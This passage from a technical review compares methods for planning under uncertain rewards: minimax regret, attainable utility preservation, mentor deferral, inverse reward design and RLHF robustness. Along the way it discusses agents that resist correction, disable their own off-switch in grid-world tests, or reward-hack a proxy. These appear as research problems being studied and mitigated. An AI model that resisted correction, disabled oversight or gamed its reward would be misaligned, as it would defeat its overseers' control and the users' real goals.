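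In the two-room flat, the cleaning robot is never more than one move from the kitchen. If its owner reveals her rewards after three steps, the bound is 1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.34. After six steps it is 0.52, which is a poor guarantee. With a discount factor of 0.99, six steps would give a bound of only 0.07. Turner also considers agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time. If every state is reachable from every other, a correction at any fixed time leaves such an agent with no regret, because the rewards it lost before then don't change its long-run average.

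Turner acknowledges that perfect corrigibility is unrealistic. A supervisor may not be able to give the agent an optimal policy for an arbitrary reward function, and the agent may resist correction or move out of the supervisor's reach. These problems weaken the positive results but not the two-door example, where the agent does badly even with a perfect supervisor.

### Averaging over reward functions instead

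Because of the irreversible case, Turner gives up on minimising worst-case regret and maximises expected value over a distribution of reward functions. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) sets this up as a game between a human and an assistant that learns the true reward function after some time t. Until then, the assistant's expected reward depends only on the average reward function. After that, it can follow the best policy for the true one. It therefore looks for a policy that earns a good average reward before t and, at t, reaches a state from which it can do well under many different reward functions.

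At the two doors, suppose exactly one of the ten options pays 1, and each is equally likely to be that one. Going left has an expected value of 0.1, and going right has an expected value of 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. The planner goes right, and would do so unless it thought option 1 had more than a 49% chance of being the good one. This answer seems more sensible and doesn't depend on a precise prior. But it does need some prior, which Regan and Boutilier wanted to avoid, and a planner that goes right could still lose 1.

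The model also makes communication very easy. In a single turn, the human either does nothing or states a reward for every state, and her message doesn't otherwise affect the world. A user who could do that would have little need for elicitation. With a real user, the agent would have to keep its options open for longer while it asked questions.

### Preparing several policies in advance

Sometimes the information arrives before the agent acts but too late to prepare a new policy. For example, a rescue team may learn which roads are blocked just before it sets out, when it only has time to use a plan it has already practised. Lutz and colleagues ask which k policies a planner should prepare if it can choose the best of them once it knows the true model. They minimise the largest regret that remains after that choice.

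Suppose the feasible set is the line between r₁ and r₂, and the planner can prepare any of the earlier policies A, S and B. If it prepares only one, without randomising, it chooses A, with a maximum regret of 4. If it can prepare two, it chooses A and B, and uses A near r₁ and B near r₂. Its maximum regret then falls to 0.43, at the point between r₁ and r₂ where S is best. With all three policies, the regret is zero.

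Lutz and colleagues' algorithm, KAPS, divides a finite list of MDPs into k groups and finds one policy for each group. To avoid trying every division, it assigns one MDP at a time and abandons a partial division once it can prove that the regret will be no lower than the best found so far. This is safe because adding an MDP to a group never lowers the group's minimax regret. A second search of the same kind finds each group's policy by fixing or forbidding one action in one state at a time.

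Even without dividing the list, finding one deterministic policy that minimises the largest regret across several MDPs is NP-hard. In the proof, the MDPs share one state for each variable in a logical formula, where the agent sets that variable to true or false. Each MDP represents one clause of the formula and gives a reward of 1 if any of the agent's choices satisfies that clause. A policy with zero regret in every MDP therefore assigns truth values that satisfy the whole formula.

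In tests on six kinds of problem, adding a second policy always reduced maximum regret more than adding any later one. One problem was a frozen lake with seven possible layouts of holes, where the agent earns 1 for reaching the goal. The best single policy had a maximum regret of 1.00, so under some layout it almost never reached a goal that another policy would almost always have reached. Adding a second policy reduced the maximum regret to zero. It also removed all the regret in a power-management problem, where the best single policy had a maximum regret of 5.92, and reduced it substantially in the others.

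The maintenance problem is closest to Regan and Boutilier's setting, because only the rewards are uncertain. A machine gradually wears out, and its owner can wait, service it, repair it or replace it. The 18 MDPs combine three repair costs with six replacement costs. For the smallest version, the best single policy had a maximum regret of 555. This is about 0.56 per step, because the discount factor of 0.999 gives all the steps a total weight of 1,000. KAPS found the best pair of policies for versions with up to 501 states, or up to 100 combinations of costs, within about 100 seconds.

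The benefit of a second policy is an empirical finding, and it doesn't hold for the ten irreversible options. Without randomising, nine prepared policies still leave one option uncovered, and it could be the only good one. The maximum regret therefore stays at 1 until a tenth policy reduces it to zero. Two policies presumably do well in the benchmarks because similar behaviour works well in many of the MDPs on each list.

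Applying the method to a polytope of reward functions would also require checking more than its corners. A single policy's maximum regret always occurs at a corner, but A and B together have zero regret at both ends of the line and a loss of 0.43 between them. A planner that checked only the ends would miss that loss.

### Keeping other goals within reach

If nobody knows which options will matter, the agent could try to keep most of them. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposes a method called attainable utility preservation (AUP). It treats reward design as a repeated process in which the designer supplies a reward function, watches the agent and corrects the function. A factory robot that breaks expensive equipment in the first round can't undo the damage after the correction.

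AUP gives the agent its main reward function R and a list of auxiliary ones, which can be random. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the value, under auxiliary function i, of taking action a in state s and then acting optimally for that function. Let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The penalty for an action is the total change it makes to these values:

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The agent then maximises

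R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

where Scale(s) is usually the sum of the values Qᵢ(s, ∅), and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Breaking a machine makes many other goals harder to achieve, so it incurs a large penalty even if none of the auxiliary functions is the true one. Unlike Regan and Boutilier, Turner and colleagues don't need the true reward function to be on their list. They say they can't assume that a designer is able to specify a reasonable feasible set.

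They tested the method in five small grid worlds. In four of them, the agent should reach a goal without pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its own off-switch or blocking a pallet on its way to a worker. In the fifth, it should rescue a vase from a conveyor belt without putting it back afterwards. The table shows where each version failed.

| Version | Failed on |
|---|---|
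| Ordinary agent without a penalty | crate, person, off-switch |
| AUP, comparing each action with doing nothing from now on | none |
| AUP, comparing with the starting state | off-switch, pallet |
| AUP, comparing with never having acted | vase |
| AUP, penalising only losses of value | off-switch |
| AUP, without a model to look several steps ahead | off-switch |

The penalty can fail if it uses the wrong comparison. If it compares the world with one in which the agent never acted, the agent is still penalized for the vase it rescued, so it collects its reward and then puts the vase back to be broken. If the penalty counts only losses, the agent has no reason to leave its off-switch alone, because staying on increases what it can achieve. Looking only one step ahead also makes the penalty for disabling the switch far too small. In an example from Turner and colleagues, the penalty is 1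 when it should be 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at the discount factor of 0.996 used in the tests.

The method assumes that an agent's ability to achieve one goal is correlated with its ability to achieve others. The tests partly support this, since five random auxiliary functions were enough to prevent side effects. Turner also reports that AUP worked in larger environments based on Conway's Game of Life. But AUP does not bound regret under the true reward function. A robot that reads its owner's private letters may harm her without making any other goal much harder to achieve. The designer also has to choose λ. In the grid worlds, reaching the goal ended the episode and reduced every auxiliary value to zero, so the agent never reached the goal when λ was above 1.

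### Deferring to a mentor

An agent that doesn't know enough could let someone else choose. Cohen and Hutter design an idealised agent of this kind in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). The agent considers a large set of world models that predict its observations and rewards, and it updates their probabilities as it acts. At each step, it selects models from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds β. It then finds the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models, which is a form of maximin.

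The agent lets a mentor choose the next action if its own worst-case value is zero, or if the mentor would do better by more than a random margin under a randomly drawn guess about the mentor and the world. Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking for help falls to zero.

Under their safety theorem, an agent that is pessimistic enough will probably never cause an event that has not happened before, although the mentor might. Suppose the event is a fire, and consider a twin of the true world model that is identical until the first fire and gives zero reward forever afterwards. Until a fire occurs, no observation can distinguish the two, so the twin's probability stays a fixed fraction of the true model's. If β is high enough, the agent always takes the twin into account. Starting a fire then has a worst-case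 value of zero, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor, even if nobody has described fires to it or told it that they are bad.

The probability that the agent respects the precedent is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c w)

where w is the probability that the agent initially gives the true model, and c is the twin's initial probability divided by w. If w and c are both 0.1, a β of 0.95 guarantees nothing, because the formula gives −4. To get a 95% guarantee, β would have to be 0.9995. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor choose for a while at the beginning, since this can make the agent much more confident in the true model before it acts alone.

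All this assumes that the true model is in the agent's collection, that the agent observes true rewards, and that the mentor is available and trustworthy. Committing to any of the ten irreversible options would be unprecedented, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent with no other useful action would defer to the mentor. Deferring solves the problem if the mentor knows which option is best. If she doesn't, she chooses instead of the agent, but the possible regret is the same.

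A guarantee of matching the mentor in the long run also doesn't help much when a single early choice decides the outcome. Cohen and Hutter explain that general regret bounds are impossible in environments with traps, from which an agent can never recover. They mention a regret bound by Kosoy (2019) for the narrower case where the agent has an expert mentor and a finite list of models that includes the true one. Cohen and Hutter's own agent is intractable to compute except with very simple collections of models. It is also as cautious about welcome novelties as about disasters, because the theorem applies to any unprecedented event that the models can represent.

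### Doing nothing by default

The simplest fallback is for the agent to do nothing until it knows more. A planner can build this into its decision rule by measuring each policy f against the policy of doing nothing, f₀:

Gain(f, r) = f · r − f₀ · r

The agent then chooses the policy whose lowest gain across the feasible set is highest. This is maximin with the value of doing nothing set to zero under every reward function, so the choice no longer depends on an arbitrary zero point. The chosen policy's lowest gain is never negative, because the agent can always do nothing.

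With a very large feasible set, however, the rule leaves almost no room for action. If the set contains a reward function and its reversal, any policy that gains under one loses the same amount under the other. No policy can therefore guarantee a gain above zero, and the agent may as well stay idle. In the ten-option example, idling is an excellent policy if the rewards become known a step later, because it loses at most 0.05. If they never become known, idling forever has a maximum regret of 1, which is worse than choosing at random.

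Inaction can also be harmful. In Lutz and colleagues' maintenance problem, an owner who always waits ends up with a failed machine that costs 8 per step. Replacing it would cost at most 6 and make it as good as new. No reward function on their list makes permanent waiting a good policy, so uncertainty about costs does not justify it.

AUP has a similar difficulty, because it measures its penalty against doing nothing. Suppose an agent that does nothing at the two doors drifts through the left one. Going right would then make most auxiliary goals easier to achieve than doing nothing would, and AUP penalises gains as well as losses. The penalty would therefore push the agent towards the left door, where it could never reach the other nine options.

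## Can a feasible set be drawn around a learned or proxy reward?

Designers usually start with a proxy reward, which stands in for the true reward and may differ from it. It is either a function they wrote or a model they trained to predict people's ratings. An agent that optimises a proxy too hard may start reward hacking, where its proxy score rises while its true performance falls. But a planner that ignores the proxy has almost every reward function in its feasible set, so its guarantee is very weak. A compromise is to treat the proxy as evidence and admit only reward functions close to it. The designer then has to decide how to measure closeness and how far from the proxy the set should extend.

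### Inverse reward design

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) assume that a designer picks a proxy reward because it produces good behaviour in the situations she has in mind. In their example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She never thinks of lava, and her training environment has none. Any reward for crossing lava would have produced the same behaviour there, so her proxy gives no evidence about the true reward for crossing it.

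They express this as a probability model. Let w be the weights of the true reward function, and let φ be the average feature totals that the robot collects in the training environment when it follows the proxy. The probability that the designer chooses this proxy is then proportional to

exp(β w · φ)

where β reflects how good she is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability distribution over the true weights. The robot becomes fairly sure about dirt and grass, but its beliefs about lava stay where they started.

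To plan, the robot draws a sample of weights from this distribution and picks the route whose lowest reward over the sample is highest. This is maximin, with the sample acting as a small feasible set. It raises the familiar problem of the arbitrary zero, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had to measure rewards relative to a baseline. Of the three they tried, the average feature totals from the training environment worked best. They also found it safer to take the worst case separately at each step. In principle this gives the adversary too much power, but a small sample may not contain a single set of weights that is bad for every unfamiliar terrain at once.

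In tests on grid maps with 5% lava, this robot entered lava less often than one that optimized the proxy as written. It did so even when it had no lava detector, only 50 noisy measurements of each square. Both robots did much worse when the proxy relied on a terrain classifier, which sometimes mistook lava for the target.

The designer controls the size of the set through β, the prior and the number of samples. A larger sample is more likely to include extreme weights, which makes the robot more cautious. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did not study how real designers make mistakes, so little evidence supports any particular choice of these settings. They also point out that the robot avoids not only lava but also unfamiliar good things, such as a giant pot of gold. If the prior gives no weight to anything like the true reward function, the method can't recover it. That could easily happen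 if the robot described terrain by its colour values, because a weighted sum of red, green and blue is unlikely to capture what Alice wants.

### Reward functions that correlate with the proxy

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, define closeness by correlation. They assume that the designer has a reference policy, such as one already in use. A reward function R belongs to the set if its correlation with the proxy is r across the state-action pairs that the reference policy visits. Let P be the proxy, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over those visits. The conditions on R are:

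average of R = 0
average of R² = 1
average of R × P = r

The first two conditions give every candidate reward the same zero and the same unit. Maximin requires this common scale, but candidate rewards usually don't share one. Here the reference policy is worth 0 under every candidate, so a policy's value is its gain over the reference policy. Liu and colleagues choose the policy whose lowest gain across the candidates is highest, so their main method is maximin, not minimax regret.

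The set isn't a polytope, but its worst case has a simple formula. Any candidate can be written as

R = rP + √(1 − r²) U

where U has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with P. If a policy's average rescaled proxy reward is a, the first term earns it ra. The adversary controls only U. The policy's departure from the reference is f/f_ref − 1, its frequency for each pair relative to the reference policy's, minus 1. Call the average square of this departure χ². A part of size a² lies in the direction of P, where the adversary has no influence. The adversary points U directly against the rest, so the policy's lowest value is

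ra − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − a²)

Suppose a robot's reference policy divides its time equally among a kitchen, a hall and a bathroom, and the rescaled proxy rewards are 1.22, 0 and −1.22. With three rooms, only two reward functions have a given correlation r with the proxy. If r is 0.3, they are (1.04, −1.35, 0.31) and (−0.31, 1.35, −1.04). Always cleaning the kitchen could be worth −0.31, which is worse than the reference policy. Spending two-thirds of the time in the kitchen and the rest in the hall guarantees 0.24. If r is 0.9, always cleaning the kitchen guarantees 0.79 and the split guarantees 0.73. The planner switches from the split to the kitchen when r passes about 0.87.

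Minimax regret would give a slightly different answer. With r at 0.3, the robot would clean the kitchen 59% of the time and the hall otherwise, which limits the loss to 0.98.

The formula resembles that of an earlier method, occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO), by Laidlaw and colleagues (2025). ORPO maximises the proxy reward minus a penalty proportional to √χ², so it penalises any departure from the reference policy, whereas Liu and colleagues penalise only the part that the proxy doesn't support. The split between kitchen and hall departs from the reference exactly in line with the proxy, so their formula doesn't penalise it, but ORPO does.

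Neither the correlation nor the other two conditions constrain the rewards of state-action pairs that the reference policy never visits. The adversary can make those pairs arbitrarily bad, so a maximin planner has to avoid them entirely. Minimax regret would fail because such a pair could also be arbitrarily good, so both visiting it and avoiding it could cause unlimited regret. Minimising regret over this set would require separate limits on the rewards of unvisited pairs.

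### Does it work, and who chooses the correlation?

Liu and colleagues tested the method on traffic control, pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing, a small tomato-watering game and language-model training. They trained the policies on the proxy alone and measured the true reward afterward. For the language model, they used a larger reward model as the true reward.

| Test | Correlation r | Reference policy | ORPO | Worst-case method |
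|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 | −1,004 | −666 | −750 |
| Pandemic | 0.7 | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 |
| Insulin (thousands) | 0.9 | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 |
| Tomatoes | 0.4 | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 |
| Language model | 0.4 | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 |

ORPO earned more true reward than the worst-case method in three of the five tests, but it fell below the reference policy in the pandemic test. The worst-case method beat the reference policy in all five.

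The worst-case method did much better on its own criterion, the lowest value. In the insulin test it scored −1.7, against −255 for ORPO with a matching penalty. But its lowest values were also negative in the traffic (−268), pandemic (−63) and tomato (−1.4) tests. The reference policy guarantees 0, so the best worst-case policy must have a lowest value of at least 0. Training therefore didn't find that policy, perhaps because it relies on a neural network to estimate how far each policy departs from the reference. The negative values also mean that the theory didn't guarantee the improvements shown in the table.

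The true reward depends heavily on r, which the designer has to choose. In the tomato test, setting r to 0.4 gave a true reward of 8.24, but 0.1 gave 0.13 and 0.7 gave 0.16, both far below the reference policy's 5.96. Liu and colleagues say that they tried several values and kept the one whose policy had the best worst case. This criterion is questionable because raising r improves the worst case of any policy that beats the reference on the proxy, even if the policy stays the same. In the insulin test, it led them to choose 0.9, although 0.8 would have given a better true reward (−33.3 thousand instead of −48.2 thousand).

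A better way is to measure r. If somebody can supply the true reward for a sample of the state-action pairs that the reference policy visits, the designer can calculate the correlation and a confidence interval. With 100 independent pairs and a measured correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval runs from about 0.34 to 0.63. The lower end is the cautious choice for r, because the guarantee still holds for any policy that beats the reference on the proxy if the true correlation is higher. If the true correlation is lower than the chosen r, the true reward function is outside the set and the policy can do worse than guaranteed. The sample also gives no evidence about pairs that the reference policy never visits.

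For cases where r remains unknown, Liu and colleagues propose minimising regret over r, though they have not tested this. Let J(f, r) be the lowest value of policy f when the correlation is r. They define

Regret(f, r) = max { J(g, r) : g ∈ F } − J(f, r)

and look for the policy whose largest regret over all plausible values of r is smallest. Suppose r in the three-room example could be either 0.3 or 0.9. Always cleaning the kitchen gives up 0.55 of the best available guarantee if r is 0.3. The two-thirds split gives up only 0.06 if r is 0.9, so it is much the safer of the two. This regret differs from Regan and Boutilier's, because it compares the guarantees of two policies, and each guarantee may come from a different reward function. A small value therefore doesn't limit how much the user loses under her own reward function.

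Liu and colleagues also try a narrower set, in which every reward is a sum of known features with nonnegative weights. This rules out many implausible candidates, and the worst-case weights show the designer which features her proxy leaves unprotected. In the traffic test, though, the true reward depended on commuting time, which the proxy replaced with speed. When the researchers measured worst cases using the true reward's features, the policies trained on the narrower set lost much of their advantage, while those trained on the general set did almost as well as before.

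### Minimising regret near a learned reward

In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) minimise maximum regret in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model then learns to give responses that the reward model scores highly. Gao and colleagues (2023) found that after enough of this training, the reward model's score keeps rising while quality, as judged by a stronger reward model, starts to fall.

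For a single prompt, list the n possible responses and their learned scores q₁, …, qₙ, with the highest first. The feasible set contains every list of true scores s whose total error is at most a budget δ:

|s₁ − q₁| + … + |sₙ − qₙ| ≤ δ

Wang and colleagues begin more generally, with a set of probability distributions over reward functions. They use the Wasserstein distance to measure how far each distribution is from the learned reward model. This distance is roughly the average amount scores must change to turn one distribution into the other. A policy's expected value depends only on the average scores, so the problem reduces to the set above. In Regan and Boutilier's terms, it is a one-step problem over a polytope with 2n corners, each of which adds δ to one score or subtracts δ from it.

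Let pᵢ be the probability that the policy gives response i. If the adversary compares the policy with always giving response i, raising that response's score by a small amount x increases the regret by (1 − pᵢ)x. Lowering the score of another response j increases it by pⱼx, which can't be more, because pⱼ is at most 1 − pᵢ. The adversary therefore does best to spend the whole budget on response i, and the policy's maximum regret is

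MaxRegret(p) = δ + max { qᵢ − δpᵢ } − Σ pⱼqⱼ

where the maximum is over all the responses. The most dangerous response is the one with the largest qᵢ − δpᵢ, meaning a response with a high learned score that the policy rarely gives.

The planner finds the best policy by starting with all the probability on the top response and moving some of it to the others. Reducing the danger from response i to a level t requires pᵢ = (qᵢ − t)/δ. Lowering t by a small amount cuts the maximum regret by the same amount, but shifting probability from the top response to each other response above the level adds back (q₁ − qᵢ)/δ times the change in t. Lowering t is therefore worthwhile as long as the gaps q₁ − qᵢ for the responses above it add up to less than δ. The planner also has to stop when the top response, which is losing probability, becomes as dangerous as the others. Wang and colleagues call this a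 water-filling rule, with t as the water level.

For example, three responses might have learned scores of 2, 1.5 and 0, with a budget of 1. The policy's worst-case regret is determined by the response with the highest value after subtracting the budget times that response's probability from its score. If the policy always gives the top response, the second response has the highest value, at 1.5, while the top one has 2 − 1 = 1. Moving a quarter of the probability to the second response brings both values to 1.25, and the planner shifts no more probability after that.

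| Rule | Probabilities | Expected learned score | Lowest expected score | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest learned score | 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Minimax regret | 0.75, 0.25, 0 | 1.875 | 1.125 | 0.375 |
| Maximin | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1.75 | 1.25 | 0.75 |

Under maximin, the adversary lowers the score of whichever response the planner is most likely to choose. The planner responds by dividing the probability equally between the top two responses, even though one scores higher. This protects the planner if the top response is worse than predicted. But if the top response is better than predicted, the planner still chooses the other one half the time, and minimax regret counts the missed reward as a loss. Randomising is also easier to defend here than in a single choice, because a language model already samples its responses and answers many prompts.

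Wang and colleagues prove that if the learned scores rank the responses correctly, the minimax-regret policy has at least as high a true value as the maximin policy. This is limited support for minimax regret, because when the ranking is correct, always giving the top response is better still and there is no need to hedge. The theorem doesn't cover the case that motivates both rules, where the reward model ranks a bad response first.

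If the true scores lie outside the set, the guarantee weakens gradually. Each unit of total error beyond δ can add at most one unit of regret, because changing a score by one unit changes the difference between two policies by at most one unit. Suppose δ is 1 but the second response is really worth 3.5, which makes the error 2. The policy's regret is then 1.125, which is above the original limit of 0.375 but within the extended limit of 1.375.

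### From one prompt to a language model

A language model has too many possible responses to list, so Wang and colleagues approximate the rule. For each prompt, they sample a group of responses and add a bonus to each response's learned score. The bonus is largest for high-scoring responses that the model is unlikely to give. They train the model with GRPO, a standard method that compares the sampled responses with one another.

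They set the initial budget by scoring a small pilot set of responses with both the proxy and a stronger reward model and taking the average difference. The budget grows during training as the language model moves away from its starting point, because the proxy is probably less reliable on unfamiliar responses. They tune the remaining settings on held-out prompts, again using the stronger model's scores. The size of the set is therefore better supported by evidence than in the other methods, but only for a designer who has a better reward model. Such a designer could also simply use that model to decide when to stop training, at the point where quality peaks.

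The main experiment trained a language model with half a billion parameters, using a proxy that agreed with the stronger model on 85.7% of comparisons. The table shows each method's largest improvement over the starting model, as scored by the stronger model and averaged over five runs. PPO is another standard training method.

| Method | Best improvement |
|---|---|
| Minimax regret, full version | 1.43 |
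| GRPO | 1.27 |
| PPO | 1.20 |
| Minimax regret, simpler bonus | 1.17 |
| Four other methods against over-optimisation | 0.87 to 1.00 |
| Maximin | 0.79 |

The full version did best, but the simpler one, which gives the whole bonus to one response in each group, did worse than plain GRPO. The benefit therefore seems to depend on the details of the bonus as well as on the choice of regret. All the competing remedies also did worse than no remedy, so they may have been poorly tuned. Maximin used the same budget information as minimax regret, and a smaller budget might have suited it better.

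The experiment is only loosely linked to the exact rule. The default budget is 2.5 for each response in the sampled group, equivalent to 2.5 for every possible response to the prompt. Under the exact rule, a budget that large would give each response except the top one a probability of at most a few times 1/n, where n is the number of possible responses. Because n is astronomically large, a useful language model behaves nothing like this. The results are encouraging evidence for the bonus, but they don't show that the trained model came close to minimising its maximum regret over the stated set.

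### Repairing the proxy with preferences

A designer can also use the user's answers to determine how far the true reward function may be from the proxy. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) write the true reward as the proxy plus a correction learned from comparisons of trajectories. In each round they train a policy on the current reward function, then ask the user to compare its behaviour with that of a reference policy. When the proxy ranks a pair wrongly, the method favours lowering the reward of the worse trajectory over raising that of the better one. This suits proxies that reward bad behaviour too highly, an error they argue is the usual cause of reward hacking.

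The theoretical version of the method tracks which policies could still be optimal. It assumes that a trajectory's reward is a weighted sum of known features, and maintains a range of plausible weights around the current estimate. A policy remains a candidate if, for every alternative, some plausible weights make it at least as good as that alternative. When the alternatives include randomised policies, the candidates are the same as Regan and Boutilier's nondominated policies, except that the feasible set is an ellipsoid instead of a polytope.

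Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use the list to choose questions. The most informative question compares the two policies on the list whose difference in value is most uncertain. The method asks that question unless the current policy and the reference policy are both on the list and the difference between them is nearly as uncertain, in which case it compares those two.

They prove that the total shortfall over T rounds then grows roughly with the square root of T, so running a hundred times as many rounds cuts the average shortfall per round to about a tenth. This total is regret under the true reward function, not the largest regret over a feasible set. The result does not limit the loss of a user who stops early.

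In this version the comparisons determine the size of the set, which shrinks in the directions they have tested. The set still depends on assumptions about the features, the largest possible weights and how often people choose the worse trajectory. If the true reward depends on a feature that isn't in the list, the set can exclude that reward no matter how many questions the user answers.

In their experiments, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues always compared the current policy with the reference policy, because they found the list intractable to compute for the complex reward functions they tested. The bound on total shortfall therefore doesn't apply to their results. A separate theorem for this simpler strategy guarantees that once the learned policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy, provided that the preferences contain no errors and the comparisons cover everything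 either policy might do.

On the traffic, pandemic, insulin and tomato problems, the method matched or beat every alternative, including methods that learned a reward function from scratch, within the number of comparisons allowed. It usually needed fewer comparisons. Simulated users who made some random errors provided the comparisons, and each result is an average of only three runs. In the insulin problem, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse, so the repair had not removed every error that an agent could exploit.

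### Varying the environment instead of the reward

Minimax regret can also help when the reward function is correct but the agent learns the wrong goal from it. Suppose a cleaning robot trains in a thousand flats, and in 990 of them the dirt is in the kitchen. It may learn to go to the kitchen rather than to look for dirt. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, because the robot remains competent in a new flat but pursues the wrong goal.

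*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek and others, 2025) applies minimax regret to this problem, with an adversary that chooses environments rather than reward functions. A robot that always goes to the kitchen loses all the reward in the ten unusual flats but only 1% of the available reward on average, so ordinary training does little to correct it. An adversary that maximizes regret would choose those flats, and the robot would have to learn to find the dirt.

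Here the designer sets the size of the set by deciding which environments the adversary can choose from. Evidence about where the robot will work can support that decision, and is often easier to get than evidence about what people want. If every training flat has its dirt in the kitchen, the adversary can't choose a flat with dirt elsewhere, and the robot can still fail in one. The method also calculates regret with the reward function it is given, so if that function is a flawed proxy, the robot may learn to pursue the flawed goal reliably in every flat.
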